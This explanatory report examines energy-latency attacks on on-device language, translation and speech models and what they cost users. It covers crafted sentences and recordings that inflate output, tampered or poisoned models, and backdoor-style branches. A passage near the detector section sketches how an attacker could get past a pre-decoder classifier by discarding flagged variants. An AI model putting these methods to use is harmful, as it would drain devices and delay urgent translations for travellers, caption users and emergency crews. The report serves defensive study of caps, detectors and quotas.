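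Huang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as phones get software agents, which read messages, app data and sensor readings and then act on them. An attacker could then influence the model through any of these sources without touching the model file. They present this as a subject for future research and don't report an attack.

Draining a phone with sound played nearby remains a proposal. Haque and colleagues fed their altered recordings directly into the recognisers as data. A loudspeaker, a room's echo and a phone's microphone would all change the sound, and the fine alterations might not survive. Wu and colleagues made altered sound work through the air, but their attack stopped a translation and wasn't designed to lengthen the output. A voice message avoids the loudspeaker and the room, but it usually passes through compression, which weakened Cheng and colleagues' attack.

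**A tampered model.** Researchers have repeatedly altered models taken from real apps. DeepPayload adds a hidden branch that changes the model's answers when a trigger appears, and TYPHON rewrites selected weights without any training. The best evidence of how often such tampering is possible comes from THEMIS, a tool that marks a model so that its owner can recognise stolen copies. To add the mark, THEMIS must extract the model and rewrite some of its weights. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81 percent. It failed mainly where the app resisted repackaging or decrypted its model in an unfamiliar way.

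The attacker must also get the altered app onto other people's phones. Paul and Kourtellis assumed a malicious app with full control of the phone. An attacker with that much control could drain the battery more simply, such as by running pointless calculations in the background. But a tampered model is harder to notice, because the app still works and the extra energy use looks like its normal consumption. However, sponge poisoning added almost nothing to the energy use in Wang and colleagues' phone tests.

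Tampering that targets output length could do more damage. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that flips individual bits in a model's memory to change when the model produces its end token. Huang and colleagues describe malicious code that leaves the model unchanged but alters how an app resizes, rotates or recolours pictures before they reach the model. These changes affected running time as well as accuracy. This attacker, too, has to distribute a modified app.

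A poisoned public model could spread without a malicious app, because developers would build it into their own products. The 182 identical models in the 2021 collection show how widely one supplier's model can spread, although nothing suggests that these copies were harmful. However, developers who train a public model further might unknowingly remove the poisoning.

### Enough repetitions to matter

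One crafted sentence used about 0.1 percent of the S9+'s charge, so an attacker would need about 100 translations to drain 10 percent. Three or four chat answers that ran to Apple's limit would drain the same share, based on the estimates for a Pixel 8 Pro with a 5,000 mAh battery. With Whisper, an attacker would need more than 50 recordings even in the theoretical worst case.

The phone has to compute for a similar time in both cases, even though the chat prompts look far more efficient. At 5 watts, 100 crafted translations would take about 16 minutes, and the chat answers would take about 20 to 24. Few people would watch an app produce useless text for that long, so the attack needs an app that keeps working unattended or that the user opens repeatedly.

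Automatic translation could make a phone process crafted sentences repeatedly. A single web page could hold 100 of them, and a group chat could deliver them over a day. But an app that translates only the visible part of a page would process few of them before the reader left. Crafted chat messages would also be conspicuous because their translations would be absurdly long. A tampered model would avoid this problem because it needs no crafted messages.

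### Runaway output without an attacker

Some unaltered recordings make a speech recogniser keep going until it reaches its limit on transcript length. When Haque and colleagues tested Speech2Text on the OpenSLR recordings, the longest transcript of an unaltered recording reached that limit, 1,001 tokens. The slowest unaltered recording took 8.8 seconds to transcribe, as long as the average crafted one.

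The paper doesn't report how many untouched recordings reached the cap, but the average transcript lengths allow a rough estimate. Transcripts of untouched recordings averaged 91 tokens on OpenSLR and about 22 on the other two collections. If normal OpenSLR transcripts were also about 22 tokens long, and runaway transcripts account for the rest of the average, about 7 percent of the recordings reached the cap. The share can't be much above 9 percent, because the 1,001-token transcripts alone would then raise the average above 91.

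Random noise had a similar effect on the VCTK recordings. The longest Speech2Text transcript grew from 199 tokens to 1,001, and the average rose from 22.4 to 32.6. About one transcript of that length in every hundred recordings would explain the higher average. But noise halved Speech2Text2's average on OpenSLR, from 24 tokens to 12. Whisper's transcripts never exceeded 98 tokens in these tests, with or without noise, although other tests have found loops in several versions of Whisper.

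Translation models also produce overlong output by accident. Feng and colleagues compared their own attack with four older methods that edit sentences to test a translation model's accuracy. The table shows the older methods' results for a single edit, with 1,000 seed sentences per model. Each column gives the figure for whichever method lengthened the output most.

| Translator | Largest average increase in steps | Highest step factor for one sentence |
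|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 19% | 20.2 |
| T5 | 7% | 10.5 |
| U-DL | 17% | 9.5 |
| MarianMT | 3% | 1.8 |
| FairSeq | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| AllenAI | 7% | 1.3 |

Innocent wording can cause the same failure as an attack, at least in rare cases. The best evidence among the four methods comes from SIT, which replaces a word with another that fits the sentence and is meant to produce normal sentences that a person could have written. On T5, SIT's highest factor is consistent with an output that reached the apparent limit of 115 steps. On U-DL, its highest factor equals 200 divided by 31, which is consistent with an output that reached the cap of 200.

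SIT's edits shortened T5's output by 8 percent on average. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of NMTSloth's character insertions slowed the Helsinki model enough to meet their strict threshold, while fewer than 5 percent of the edits from each of the four older methods did.

### Are accidents likelier than attacks?

Most people are probably more likely to encounter such an input by accident than through an attack. An accident requires only an ordinary input and a model prone to running too long. Whisper looped on the GDELT Project's news broadcast, and small chat models sometimes looped on Tao and colleagues' requests. Even if only one voice message in a thousand caused a runaway transcript, someone who transcribed 20 a day would get one about every 50 days.

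That comparison is less useful for someone an attacker has targeted. It is also about how often runaways happen, and an attacker who found a good way to deliver these inputs could cause many in a short time.

The 2026 reviews don't document real attacks to compare with these accidents. Huang and colleagues discuss energy-latency attacks on phones but describe no case of an attacker draining a user's battery. They also note that most security research on neural models on phones concerns images, and that the risks of language models on phones still need study. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for models that run on users' devices. It rates how well the defences protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, the property that battery attacks threaten.

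The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that none have happened. Someone whose battery runs down early has little reason to suspect that a sentence caused it, and a phone's battery statistics show which app used the energy but not which input made it do so. Researchers have slowed down live translation services, but they sent the requests themselves.

App developers could better distinguish attacks from accidents by recording, for each request, the number of decoding steps, the model version and whether the end token or the cap stopped the output. They wouldn't need to store the text. Accidental runaway outputs should be scattered among many users and become more common with noisy recordings or after a change of model. An attack would more likely appear as a burst from a few senders or web pages. A single runaway sentence isn't enough to identify an attack, since a typing mistake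 and a deliberately inserted letter can produce the same text.

Anyone can measure the accident rate for a public model by running ordinary messages and recordings through it and counting how many reach the cap. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen inputs reached it, the true rate would very probably be below one in a thousand, because a rate that high would produce at least one such input in 95 percent of these tests.

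## What does the drain mean for people who need an answer quickly?

The delay usually harms someone waiting for a translation long before the battery drain does. The crafted sentence on the Galaxy S9+ probably took about ten seconds to translate, and people in conversation start to mind a wait of two to four seconds. One such sentence can therefore make an answer useless, while emptying even a fairly low battery takes dozens. The harm from either depends on how soon the person needs the answer and how else they could get it.

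### A phone at 20 percent

Suppose a traveller has a phone like the S9+ with 20 percent charge left and will reach a charger in two hours. The screen stays on, so the phone draws 1 watt even when idle. The traveller translates a sentence once a minute and needs each answer within four seconds. Running at 5 watts, the phone takes about 0.3 seconds to translate an ordinary sentence and 9.7 seconds to translate the crafted one.

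Engineers who design systems with deadlines use two quantities for this, and Gu and colleagues recommend both for studies of delay attacks:

slack = deadline − time of arrival

lateness = time of arrival − deadline, or zero if the answer is on time

The translation of an ordinary sentence arrives 3.7 seconds before the person needs it, but that of a crafted one is 5.7 seconds late. The first crafted sentence already causes this delay, though it uses only 0.1 percent of a full charge.

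The battery takes much longer to become a problem. A fifth of its capacity is 9,700 joules. Keeping the screen on for two hours uses 7,200, which leaves 2,500 for translation. A crafted sentence uses 39 joules beyond what the phone uses when idle, and an ordinary one uses at most 1.3.

| Crafted sentences among the 120 | Total time spent waiting | Charge left after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 s | 4.8% |
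| 1 | 48 s | 4.8% |
| 12 | 2.5 min | 3.9% |
| 60 | 10 min | 0.2% |
| 120 | 16 min | none (empty after 98 min) |

The phone dies before the traveller reaches the charger only if at least 63 of the 120 sentences are crafted. That number depends heavily on how much charge the phone can spare. If it started at 16 percent instead of 20, only 560 joules would be left for translation, and 11 crafted sentences would be enough. Heat could also lengthen the wait by slowing the phone. If it slowed as much as the phone in Wang and colleagues' sponge-poisoning test, each crafted sentence would take about 12 seconds, though it might use slightly less charge.

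With a chat model, each crafted input drains the battery more. One answer at Apple's limit could use 3 to 4 percent of a larger battery, but it would also take five to nine minutes, so the delay would still become a problem before the drain did.

### When does a slower model make the whole app fail?

A voice translation passes through several stages, and an attack may slow only one of them. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect on the total. If the stage normally takes a share *s* of the total time *T*, and the attack makes it *A* times as slow, the total wait grows by a factor of

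1 + *s* × (*A* − 1)

If the user needs the answer within time *D*, it is late only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *s*

Suppose a translation app normally answers in 1 second, spends 0.3 seconds of that translating, and the user can wait 4 seconds. The answer would be late only if translation became more than 11 times as slow. On a server's main processor, inserting one character made the T5 model 2.9 times as slow on average. The same slowdown in this app would lengthen the wait to about 1.6 seconds, which few people would notice. A thirtyfold slowdown would lengthen it to almost 10 seconds.

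Gu and colleagues cite measurements of the same dilution in a self-driving system, where an attack called SlowTrack made the object tracker 454 times as slow on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times as slow. By the formula, the tracker normally takes up about 6 percent of the pipeline's running time.

An output cap can rule out a missed deadline. If the cap is ten times the normal output length, the app in the example will answer within about 3.7 seconds however good the attack is. The user might still get a screen full of useless text. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap turns a delay into a different failure, such as a truncated answer, so a test that measures only time would miss that failure.

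Some speech translators already have such limits. *Overcoming Latency Bottlenecks in On-Device Speech Translation* (Ahmed, Seide and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation translator from Meta that runs on the user's device. Its speech recogniser normally waits until its candidate transcripts agree, but has to settle on one after 1.5 seconds. Its translation component has to settle on a translation after a fixed number of output tokens.

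Delays can also build up in a queue. If someone speaks a new sentence every 4 seconds, an app that translates each one in 1 second keeps up. But if a crafted sentence takes 10 seconds, the next translation arrives 6 seconds late and the one after that 3 seconds late. The fourth arrives on time.

On a phone, the translation app shares its processor and battery with everything else the owner needs, such as maps, messages and emergency calls. The drain may therefore disrupt a different app from the one that received the crafted text.

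The effect of a missed deadline depends on the system's fallback. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note that if a vehicle stopped safely whenever its results were late, the attack would interrupt service instead of causing a crash. A translation app usually has no such automatic fallback, so its user has to decide whether to wait, try again or manage without the translation.

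### How long will people wait?

Research cited in *Wait for It* (2026), a study of delays in virtual reality, found that the gap between speakers' turns in spoken English averages about 239 milliseconds. People accept longer gaps from machines, but not much longer ones in conversation.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk freely with nine characters in virtual reality, which answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. The wait felt shorter when the character made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. A translation app that shows only a spinning icon may therefore do little to make a delay bearable.

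Maslych and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people could take a pause of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response. If the same holds when two people talk through a translation app, a late translation could make one of them seem reluctant to answer.

People are far more patient when they expect the machine to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with a chat model that began its answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay hardly changed how they used the model, and those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. But none of the participants had a patient or a stranger standing in front of them.

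The experiment also delayed the start of the answer, whereas a crafted sentence mainly delays the end. An app that displays each word as the model produces it may show a usable translation on time, followed by nonsense. An app that waits for the end token shows nothing until the whole output is finished, so it can miss the deadline on the same sentence.

Web search on phones lies between these cases. *Wait for It* cites a study in which mobile users tolerated about four times as much delay as desktop users, until their patience dropped sharply at 7 to 10 seconds. The S9+ sentence, at about 9.7 seconds, would be near the upper end of that range.

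### Live captions

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people often can't rely on the sound when captions come late. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), Thompson, Waller and colleagues asked 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate clips of live American television on a scale from 1 to 7. The clips had either the broadcaster's captions or captions from a speech recogniser, with and without a delay.

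| Captions | Delay | Quality rating | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | none | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Speech recogniser | 2 s | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| Broadcaster | none | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcaster | 8.5 s on average | 3.66 | 4.74 |

For both kinds of caption, each second of delay lowered the quality rating by roughly 0.2 points and understanding by about 0.1. Hard-of-hearing viewers minded the broadcaster's delay most and rated those captions about two points lower than the same captions without it. Deaf viewers minded less, perhaps because fewer of them also follow the sound and notice the mismatch. Some participants wrote that they preferred captions with mistakes or gaps to late ones.

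These results suggest how much a crafted recording could bother a caption user. On a server, SlothSpeech added about a quarter of a second to Whisper's average running time, which would hardly affect the ratings. On the same recordings, it added 8.5 seconds to Speech2Text's average, which matches the broadcaster's average delay. The overlong transcript would also fill the screen with useless text, an effect Thompson and colleagues did not test. Delays are probably harder to tolerate in conversation than on television, because a person who reads a question late also answers late.

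### Voice commands in cars

In *A Secondary Assessment of the Impact of Voice Interface Turn Delays*, McWilliams, Reimer and colleagues analysed recordings of 120 people driving on highways. The drivers entered addresses or called contacts by voice, using the systems built into four car models or a mounted phone. Total time spent looking away from the road tended to rise with longer delays (a correlation of 0.52), partly because a longer wait leaves more time for glances. The share of the wait that drivers spent looking away peaked at around 3 seconds and then fell. After about 4 seconds, some drivers seemed to give up on the system and return their attention to the road.

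So a late reply can distract a driver for a few seconds, but the distraction doesn't keep growing in proportion to the delay. The systems also differed in other ways, so the delay may not fully explain the difference in glances.

In *LLM-based voice assistants in vehicles*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, 28 people used a voice assistant in a driving simulator with delays of 0.5 to 6 seconds. They accepted replies within 1 second in every condition and mostly rejected delays of more than 2 seconds, though they were more tolerant when the driving or the request was harder. By that standard, a crafted recording that added 2 seconds would make the assistant unacceptable, but annoying a driver is a much smaller harm than causing an accident.

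### Ambulances and emergency departments

Emergency care is the clearest case of needing a translation quickly. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication*, Turner, Choi and colleagues (2019) staged mock emergencies with 17 ambulance and fire staff and 26 Spanish or Chinese speakers. The staff used Google Translate and QuickSpeak, an app with recorded translations of standard questions. Only 7 of the 26 speakers found Google Translate useful. Some said the staff took too long to ask their questions, and others complained of poor translations, although nobody had attacked either app. Google has since replaced the translation method used in that test, but typing a question still takes time.

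*Overcoming Language Barriers in Paramedic Care With an App* (Müller, Schröder and Noack, 2023) describes a pilot study in Germany that gave four ambulance stations an offline app with 600 recorded phrases in 18 languages. One station served a reception centre for refugees and asylum seekers. Crews used the app with 22 patients and rated communication 0.7 points better on a five-point scale than when they had no app. They also spent six to seven minutes longer at the scene, but with so few patients, that difference could be due to chance. After the app was introduced, crews met a language barrier on 35 missions, and on 8 of these they did not use the app because the patient needed immediate treatment or transport.

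Six to seven minutes is as long as the delay from about 40 crafted sentences on the S9+, so operating a translation app can take far more time than a single slow output adds. The crews also chose to do without the app in the most urgent cases, which limits the harm a slow translation could do there.

The largest study of time at the scene, *Emergency Medical Services Time on Scene and Non-Transport* (Kurkurina, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2025), leads to a similar estimate. It covered 3.5 million American ambulance calls. Before taking a patient to hospital, crews spent an average of 15.1 minutes at the scene if the patient preferred a language other than English and 14.9 minutes if there was no communication barrier. One crafted sentence would add about 1 percent to such a visit, and thirty would add almost five minutes. These averages are a poor guide to the rare cases in which ten seconds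 matter, such as when a crew has to ask about an allergy before giving a drug.

Few crews currently depend on such apps. In *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* (Möllenhoff, Uleberg and colleagues, 2026), 20 percent of 401 emergency workers in Germany, Norway and Switzerland said their station had an interpreter app. Real-time interpreting was among the functions they most wanted from a future voice assistant. They ranked response time third among eight general requirements, after reliability and ease of use. A crafted input could harm all three if it made the app freeze and then produce nonsense.

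In a hospital, how quickly a translation is needed depends on the task. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, an emergency paediatrician says that translated consent forms have to be "instant for our pace of work". Discharge instructions can wait longer. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports that translating them professionally usually takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, so a model slowed by ten seconds would still be hundreds of times faster.

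There is little evidence on AI speech translation in emergency departments. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review, reports that researchers have tried AI on written material but not on real-time interpreting. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* compares a voice app with interpreters in real clinical conversations, but its subject is accuracy.

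### Which dangers have researchers measured?

Haque and colleagues write that a speech recogniser open to delay attacks "could lead to fatalities". They give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has an accident because it takes too long to recognise the driver's instruction, but their experiments involved no vehicle. An attacker could cause this accident only by altering the driver's speech before it reached the recogniser, and only if the vehicle depended on a spoken command for something urgent.

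Gu and colleagues likewise open their survey with a car that notices a pedestrian one second late and an assistant that is unusable because it takes thirty seconds to respond. Both examples are plausible, but neither comes from a reported event or an experiment. The crash rate for SlowTrack does come from an experiment, though one run in a simulator with an attack on cameras. It supports the claim that delay can cause accidents, but it doesn't show that a crafted recording or sentence has caused one.

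For translation, researchers have measured the delay on servers and the charge used on one phone. Harm to a patient or traveller is only inferred from those measurements. Turner and colleagues' mock emergencies would be a good way to test that inference. Researchers could add a few crafted sentences to some of the conversations and record how long the crew took to get the essential facts and whether they gave up on the app.

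### Can the user just cancel?

A person whose translation is taking too long can stop it, retype the sentence or call an interpreter, so in many everyday situations a delay is not a failure. Retyping often removes the problem, because someone who types "size" will not add the stray bracket that slowed the S9+. Cancelling also saves charge if the app stops the model rather than just hiding its output. A user who cancelled after four seconds would use 16 joules above idle power instead of 39.

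But cancelling doesn't always save time. At thirty words a minute, retyping the 29-word sentence from the S9+ test would take almost a minute, six times as long as waiting for the crafted version to finish. Cancelling is clearly better for a chat answer that would otherwise run to Apple's limit. The user can't tell which case applies, because nothing on the screen shows how long the model will run.

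Retyping is also hard for the people who most need a translation. A traveller who can't read the script of a message may be unable to type it, and copying it again preserves the character that caused the delay. Replaying a voice message produces the same audio, and a deaf person can't listen to it and type out the words. A driver or paramedic may not have a hand free to type.

Interpreters are a good fallback where available. *Emergency Medical Services Time on Scene and Non-Transport* cites earlier research in which crews preferred bystanders and translation apps because they had trouble reaching telephone interpreters in time. *Designing an App to Overcome Language Barriers* says that telephone and video interpreters are often unavailable in time-critical emergencies outside hospitals. *Evaluating LingualAI* reports limited access in rural areas, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Translation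 Tools in Intensive Care Units* reports limited access in intensive care outside working hours. A bystander may help immediately but can leave things out or get them wrong.

An app with recorded phrases, like the one in the German pilot, does no decoding, so a crafted sentence can't slow it down. It helps only if someone has installed it beforehand and the question is among its phrases.

A low battery weakens several of these fallbacks at once. Someone who sees the charge falling may ration translations or turn the phone off between them, losing time even on ordinary sentences. Once the battery is empty, they also cannot use the phrase app or call an interpreter on that phone.

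## What protects a phone, and what does the protection cost?

An app can stop a runaway translation itself instead of leaving that to the user. The simplest way is to lower the output cap. Chen and colleagues advise against low caps because these would cut off real translations, but their figures suggest that caps could be far below the usual 500 to 600 tokens.

### How low can an output cap go?

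The figures cover 51.8 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. In the table, the ratio is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source sentence.

| Translation | Median length | 90th percentile | Longest | Median ratio | 90th percentile | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 24 | 52 | 97 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 3.00 |
| Chinese to English | 41 | 87 | 179 | 1.83 | 3.00 | 8.26 |
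| Chinese to Spanish | 40 | 87 | 176 | 1.57 | 2.68 | 8.50 |
| Chinese to French | 41 | 88 | 178 | 1.63 | 2.85 | 8.29 |
| Chinese to Russian | 42 | 90 | 180 | 2.25 | 5.00 | 13.75 |

Chen and colleagues point out that capping translation length at 42 would leave at least half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations incomplete. A cap at the median length, which is 42 here, would cut off about half of any set of translations. A cap of 200 would cut off none of the translations in these five language pairs. Their text also mistakenly gives the range of ratios for Chinese and Russian, 0.62 to 13.75, as the range for French and English.

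The next table compares several caps. The step factor is the largest factor by which a crafted input could multiply the decoding steps for a sentence with the median length and median ratio.

| Cap | French–English: highest step factor | French–English: cut off | Chinese–Russian: highest step factor | Chinese–Russian: cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 21 | none | 12 | none |
| 200 tokens | 8.3 | none | 4.8 | none |
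| 42 tokens | 1.8 | 10–50% | 1.0 | about half |
| 3 × source length | 2.7 | none | 1.3 | 10–50% |
| 5 × source length | 4.5 | none | 2.2 | about 10% |
| 13.75 × source length | 12.5 | none | 6.1 | none |

For French to English, a cap of three times the source length works better than a flat cap of 200 tokens, because it cuts off no translations and leaves the output much less room to grow. The same rule would truncate many Chinese-to-Russian translations. To avoid truncating any of them, a relative cap has to allow 13.75 times the source length, which is more than 200 tokens for a typical sentence but only 55 for a four-token source. An app can apply the relative and flat caps together and stop at whichever comes first, which still cuts off nothing in the table.

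If a cap used the same ratio of output length to input length for every language, it would cut off some people's translations far more often than others'. Gu and colleagues warn that caps cause this kind of unfairness and also make the output less useful.

Engineers at Meta already cap output length relative to input length. Rabatin, Seide and Chang (2024), in *Navigating the Minefield of MT Beam Search in Cascaded Streaming Speech Translation*, describe a translation model for a wearable device that sometimes fails to produce the end token. Their software stops the model after *ax* + *b* tokens, where *x* is the number of input tokens, and they chose *a* and *b* by testing. The constant *b* keeps the cap from being too low for short inputs. For example, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 40, the cap would be 52 tokens for a 4-token input and 100 for a 20-token input.

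Chen and colleagues don't state their unit of length, which matters for the flat cap. If they counted words and a model needed 1.5 tokens per word, the longest translation would have 270 tokens. A cap of 200 tokens would then cut off translations of more than 133 words, which are fewer than one in ten translations for every language pair. The lengths also come from single sentences, so an app that accepts whole paragraphs would have to split them into sentences first.

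On the Galaxy S9+, a cap of three times the source length would have stopped the translation of the 29-word sentence at about 87 tokens. If the crafted translation ran to 200 tokens, the lower cap would have cut its energy use from 48.5 joules to about 21, or to about 10 if the software recomputed earlier tokens at every step. At 5 watts, the translation time would have fallen from almost ten seconds to between two and four. These savings are calculated, because neither NMTSloth paper tested one model under several caps.

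A truncated translation can also mislead. In German, the word that negates a sentence often comes near the end, so cutting off the end could reverse the meaning. An app should therefore show that it stopped early and offer to continue.

### What should the cap count?

A cap on output length saves energy only if it stops the decoder. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results leaving it. An app that lets the model generate 512 tokens but displays only 200 saves no battery power by hiding the rest.

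Beam search adds work as well. When Rabatin and colleagues ran their translator on one core of a Snapdragon processor, processor time rose from 3.0 seconds with one candidate to 6.6 with three. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 45.7 to 46.6. Using one candidate instead of three would therefore save more than half the processor time, even on ordinary sentences, for a small loss of quality.

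Retries need a shared limit. Whisper can make up to six attempts, and a total budget of 900 steps would still allow all six for a 150-token transcript, but only two that run to 448 tokens. Switching retries off would reduce accuracy more, judging by the GDELT Project's news broadcast.

### Time limits

Hugging Face's library requires either an output cap or a time limit, and none of the 1,400 translation models with a cap also had a time limit. An app can find a suitable time limit for its phone by timing a few ordinary sentences.

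A time limit directly caps the wait, and so limits the energy used. At 5 watts, a translation that stops after four seconds uses at most 20 joules, or 0.04 percent of the S9+'s battery. The limit works equally well whether the extra time comes from longer output, recomputation or retries.

But a four-second limit cuts off more translations on slow phones. At 0.05 seconds per token, four seconds is enough for 80 tokens. At 0.1 seconds, roughly the speed of chat models on the Pixel 9a, it is enough for only 40, and more than half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations in the table are longer than that. A phone that slows down when hot would also start to cut off translations it could finish when cool. It would be safer to show the partial translation after four seconds and ask the user whether to continue, with a firm stop some seconds later.

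### Stopping output that repeats

Many runaway outputs are loops. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the same function heading and description appear over and over. Software can check for repetition while the model is writing and stop it when, for instance, the same group of tokens appears four times in a row. If the group is five tokens long, the software can stop the loop after 20 tokens. On the Pixel 8 Pro, Llama would use about 8 joules to write those 20 tokens, compared with 420 joules for the 1,024 tokens it wrote under LoopLLM's attack.

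Whisper's compression check doesn't save energy in this way, because it runs only after the model has finished an attempt.

A check for exact copies also misses many attacks. LoopLLM rewards any token from its repeated group at any step, so the tokens could appear in a changing order. Counting the distinct tokens among the last hundred would catch that. Neither check would stop a reasoning model that keeps rechecking its answer in new words, or a translation that strays from its source without repeating anything.

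A check that stops repetitive output can also cut off genuine repetition, such as a song, a table or a frightened person saying "no" ten times. A translation model can avoid some of these errors by allowing repeats that appear in the source text. A speech recogniser has no source text to compare, so its developer has to choose between cutting off some genuine repetition and letting some loops run longer.

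### Time-outs in live translation

Another reason to limit live translation is that the listener may hear nothing if the translator's candidates keep disagreeing. The conversation translator by Ahmed and colleagues can display provisional text and correct it later, but it can't take back spoken words, so it normally reads text aloud only once all its candidates agree.

To prevent that, the system forces a choice in the recogniser after 1.5 seconds. In tests with several translation candidates, it also forced a choice once one of them reached five tokens. This limits how long text stays provisional, but the decoder can continue afterwards. On a crafted input, forced finalisation alone might only make the app start reading the nonsense aloud sooner. Ahmed and colleagues based their beam search on Rabatin and colleagues' version, so their translator may also have that version's length cap, which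 stops the decoder.

The system also clears its stored context at the end of each sentence, which saves memory and keeps later steps from needing more computation as a conversation goes on.

Translating before the speaker finished lowered quality a little. BLEU scores were 0.3 to 1.7 points lower across six translation directions than with a model that waited for the full sentence, and the last word arrived 0.4 to 0.6 seconds sooner. These tests used one candidate translation, so they don't show the effect of forcing a choice among several.

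### A detector that runs before the decoder

Chen and colleagues propose detecting crafted inputs before the model translates them. The encoder has to process every sentence anyway, and they pass its output to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. If the classifier flags the sentence, the app doesn't start the decoder.

For each translator, the experiment used 1,000 seed inputs and 1,000 crafted inputs of each type. The classifier was trained on 80 percent of each group and tested on the rest. The last two columns show the overhead of a detector that handles all three types, relative to translating normal sentences.

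| Translator | Character edits | Token edits | Structure edits | All three | Added time | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| AllenAI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 98% | 0.86% | 0.79% |
| T5 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 0.18% | 0.11% |

Some of these accuracies are more precise than the test allows. The test set is a fifth of 2,000 inputs, or 400, so one error would lower the accuracy to 99.75 percent. A result such as 99.98 percent requires a larger test or an average over many repetitions, and the paper describes neither.

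Feng and colleagues tested the detector on nine models and again found an overhead of at most 1 percent. The lowest accuracy was 83.65 percent, for character edits on a model that completes sentences.

The detector may be recognising odd text rather than long output. On AllenAI's model, inserting a character lengthened the output by only 35 percent on average, so many of those inputs must have been nearly harmless, yet the detector flagged them all. If it has learned to spot unusual spellings, it will also flag typos, slang and rare names. Testing it on ordinary messages with typos would show whether it has.

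### What would false alarms mean in daily use?

If someone translates 100 sentences a day and one in 10,000 is crafted, the detector sees one crafted sentence and 9,999 ordinary ones over 100 days. The table shows results for a detector assumed to be equally accurate on both kinds.

| Accuracy | False alarms in 100 days | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,300 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% |
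| 99.98% | 2 | 33% |

At 99 percent accuracy, the app would refuse one ordinary sentence a day and stop one crafted sentence every 100 days. For someone who needs an answer quickly, the refusals would do far more harm than a single ten-second delay. Even if the test produced no false alarms on its 200 ordinary sentences, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary sentences without a false alarm.

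Even with a small overhead, a detector can also use more energy than it saves. Stopping the crafted sentence on the S9+ would save about 47 joules. If checking a sentence added 0.11 percent to the energy used to process it, as for T5 on the server, checking 10,000 ordinary sentences would use at most 18 joules. If it added 1 percent, the checks would use up to 160 joules, more than the 47 saved.

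An attacker who knows about the detector could probably get past it. NMTSloth already tries hundreds of variants of one word, so the attacker could discard those the detector flags and keep whichever of the rest produces the longest output. If the detector missed 1 percent of 324 variants, about three would remain, though they might not lengthen the output much. Neither paper tested such an attack.

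A detector would do less harm if the app responded to an alarm with a stricter output cap instead of a refusal. A false alarm on a short sentence would then usually have no effect.

### What Google and Apple enforce

Phone makers can also limit how much an app uses the language model built into the phone. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes three such limits for Gemini Nano, the model that Android's AICore service runs for other apps:

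- An app that makes too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error.
- An app that exceeds a longer quota, such as a daily one, gets an error that names battery use as the reason.
- Only the app in the foreground may use the model. A foreground service, which lets an Android app keep working while another app is on the screen, doesn't get around this rule.

Google doesn't publish the size of either quota. The number of requests alone would be a poor measure of battery use. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Gaymond, of Google DeepMind, says 10 to 20 uses a day are no concern for battery life, but continuous use can drain the battery quickly. Based on the Pixel 8 Pro estimates for other small models, twenty ordinary answers would use 3 to 12 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery, and twenty that ran to a limit of 4,096 tokens would use 53 to 83 percent. A quota on battery use could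 stop the second case even though both cases involve the same number of requests.

Quotas can also harm the user they protect. After a "busy" error, Google recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer before each new try. With waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, a user could wait 15 seconds in total, longer than the S9+ took to process the crafted sentence. If crafted messages used up an app's daily quota, the quota would limit the battery drain, but the app could lose its AI features until the quota reset.

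Apple's limits depend on whether the app is visible. In the developer forum thread *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, an Apple employee writes that rate limiting applies when the device is on battery power and the process runs in the background. A developer had reported that a request for a long story almost always failed after 17 seconds, but the employee couldn't reproduce the error on an iPhone 16 Plus. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, another developer, Enderlyn, got rid of a persistent limit by showing the analysis in its own window. Apple's reply suggests the system had treated the earlier version as background work.

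Apple's documentation for its software development kit states that rate limits don't apply to the on-device model on macOS, so developers who test on a Mac won't notice the problem.

The background rules make it harder to drain a phone while nobody is using it. For instance, a group chat full of crafted messages couldn't keep Gemini Nano working overnight. But the rules also prevent an app from using that model to translate messages before the user opens the app, so the user has to wait for the translations.

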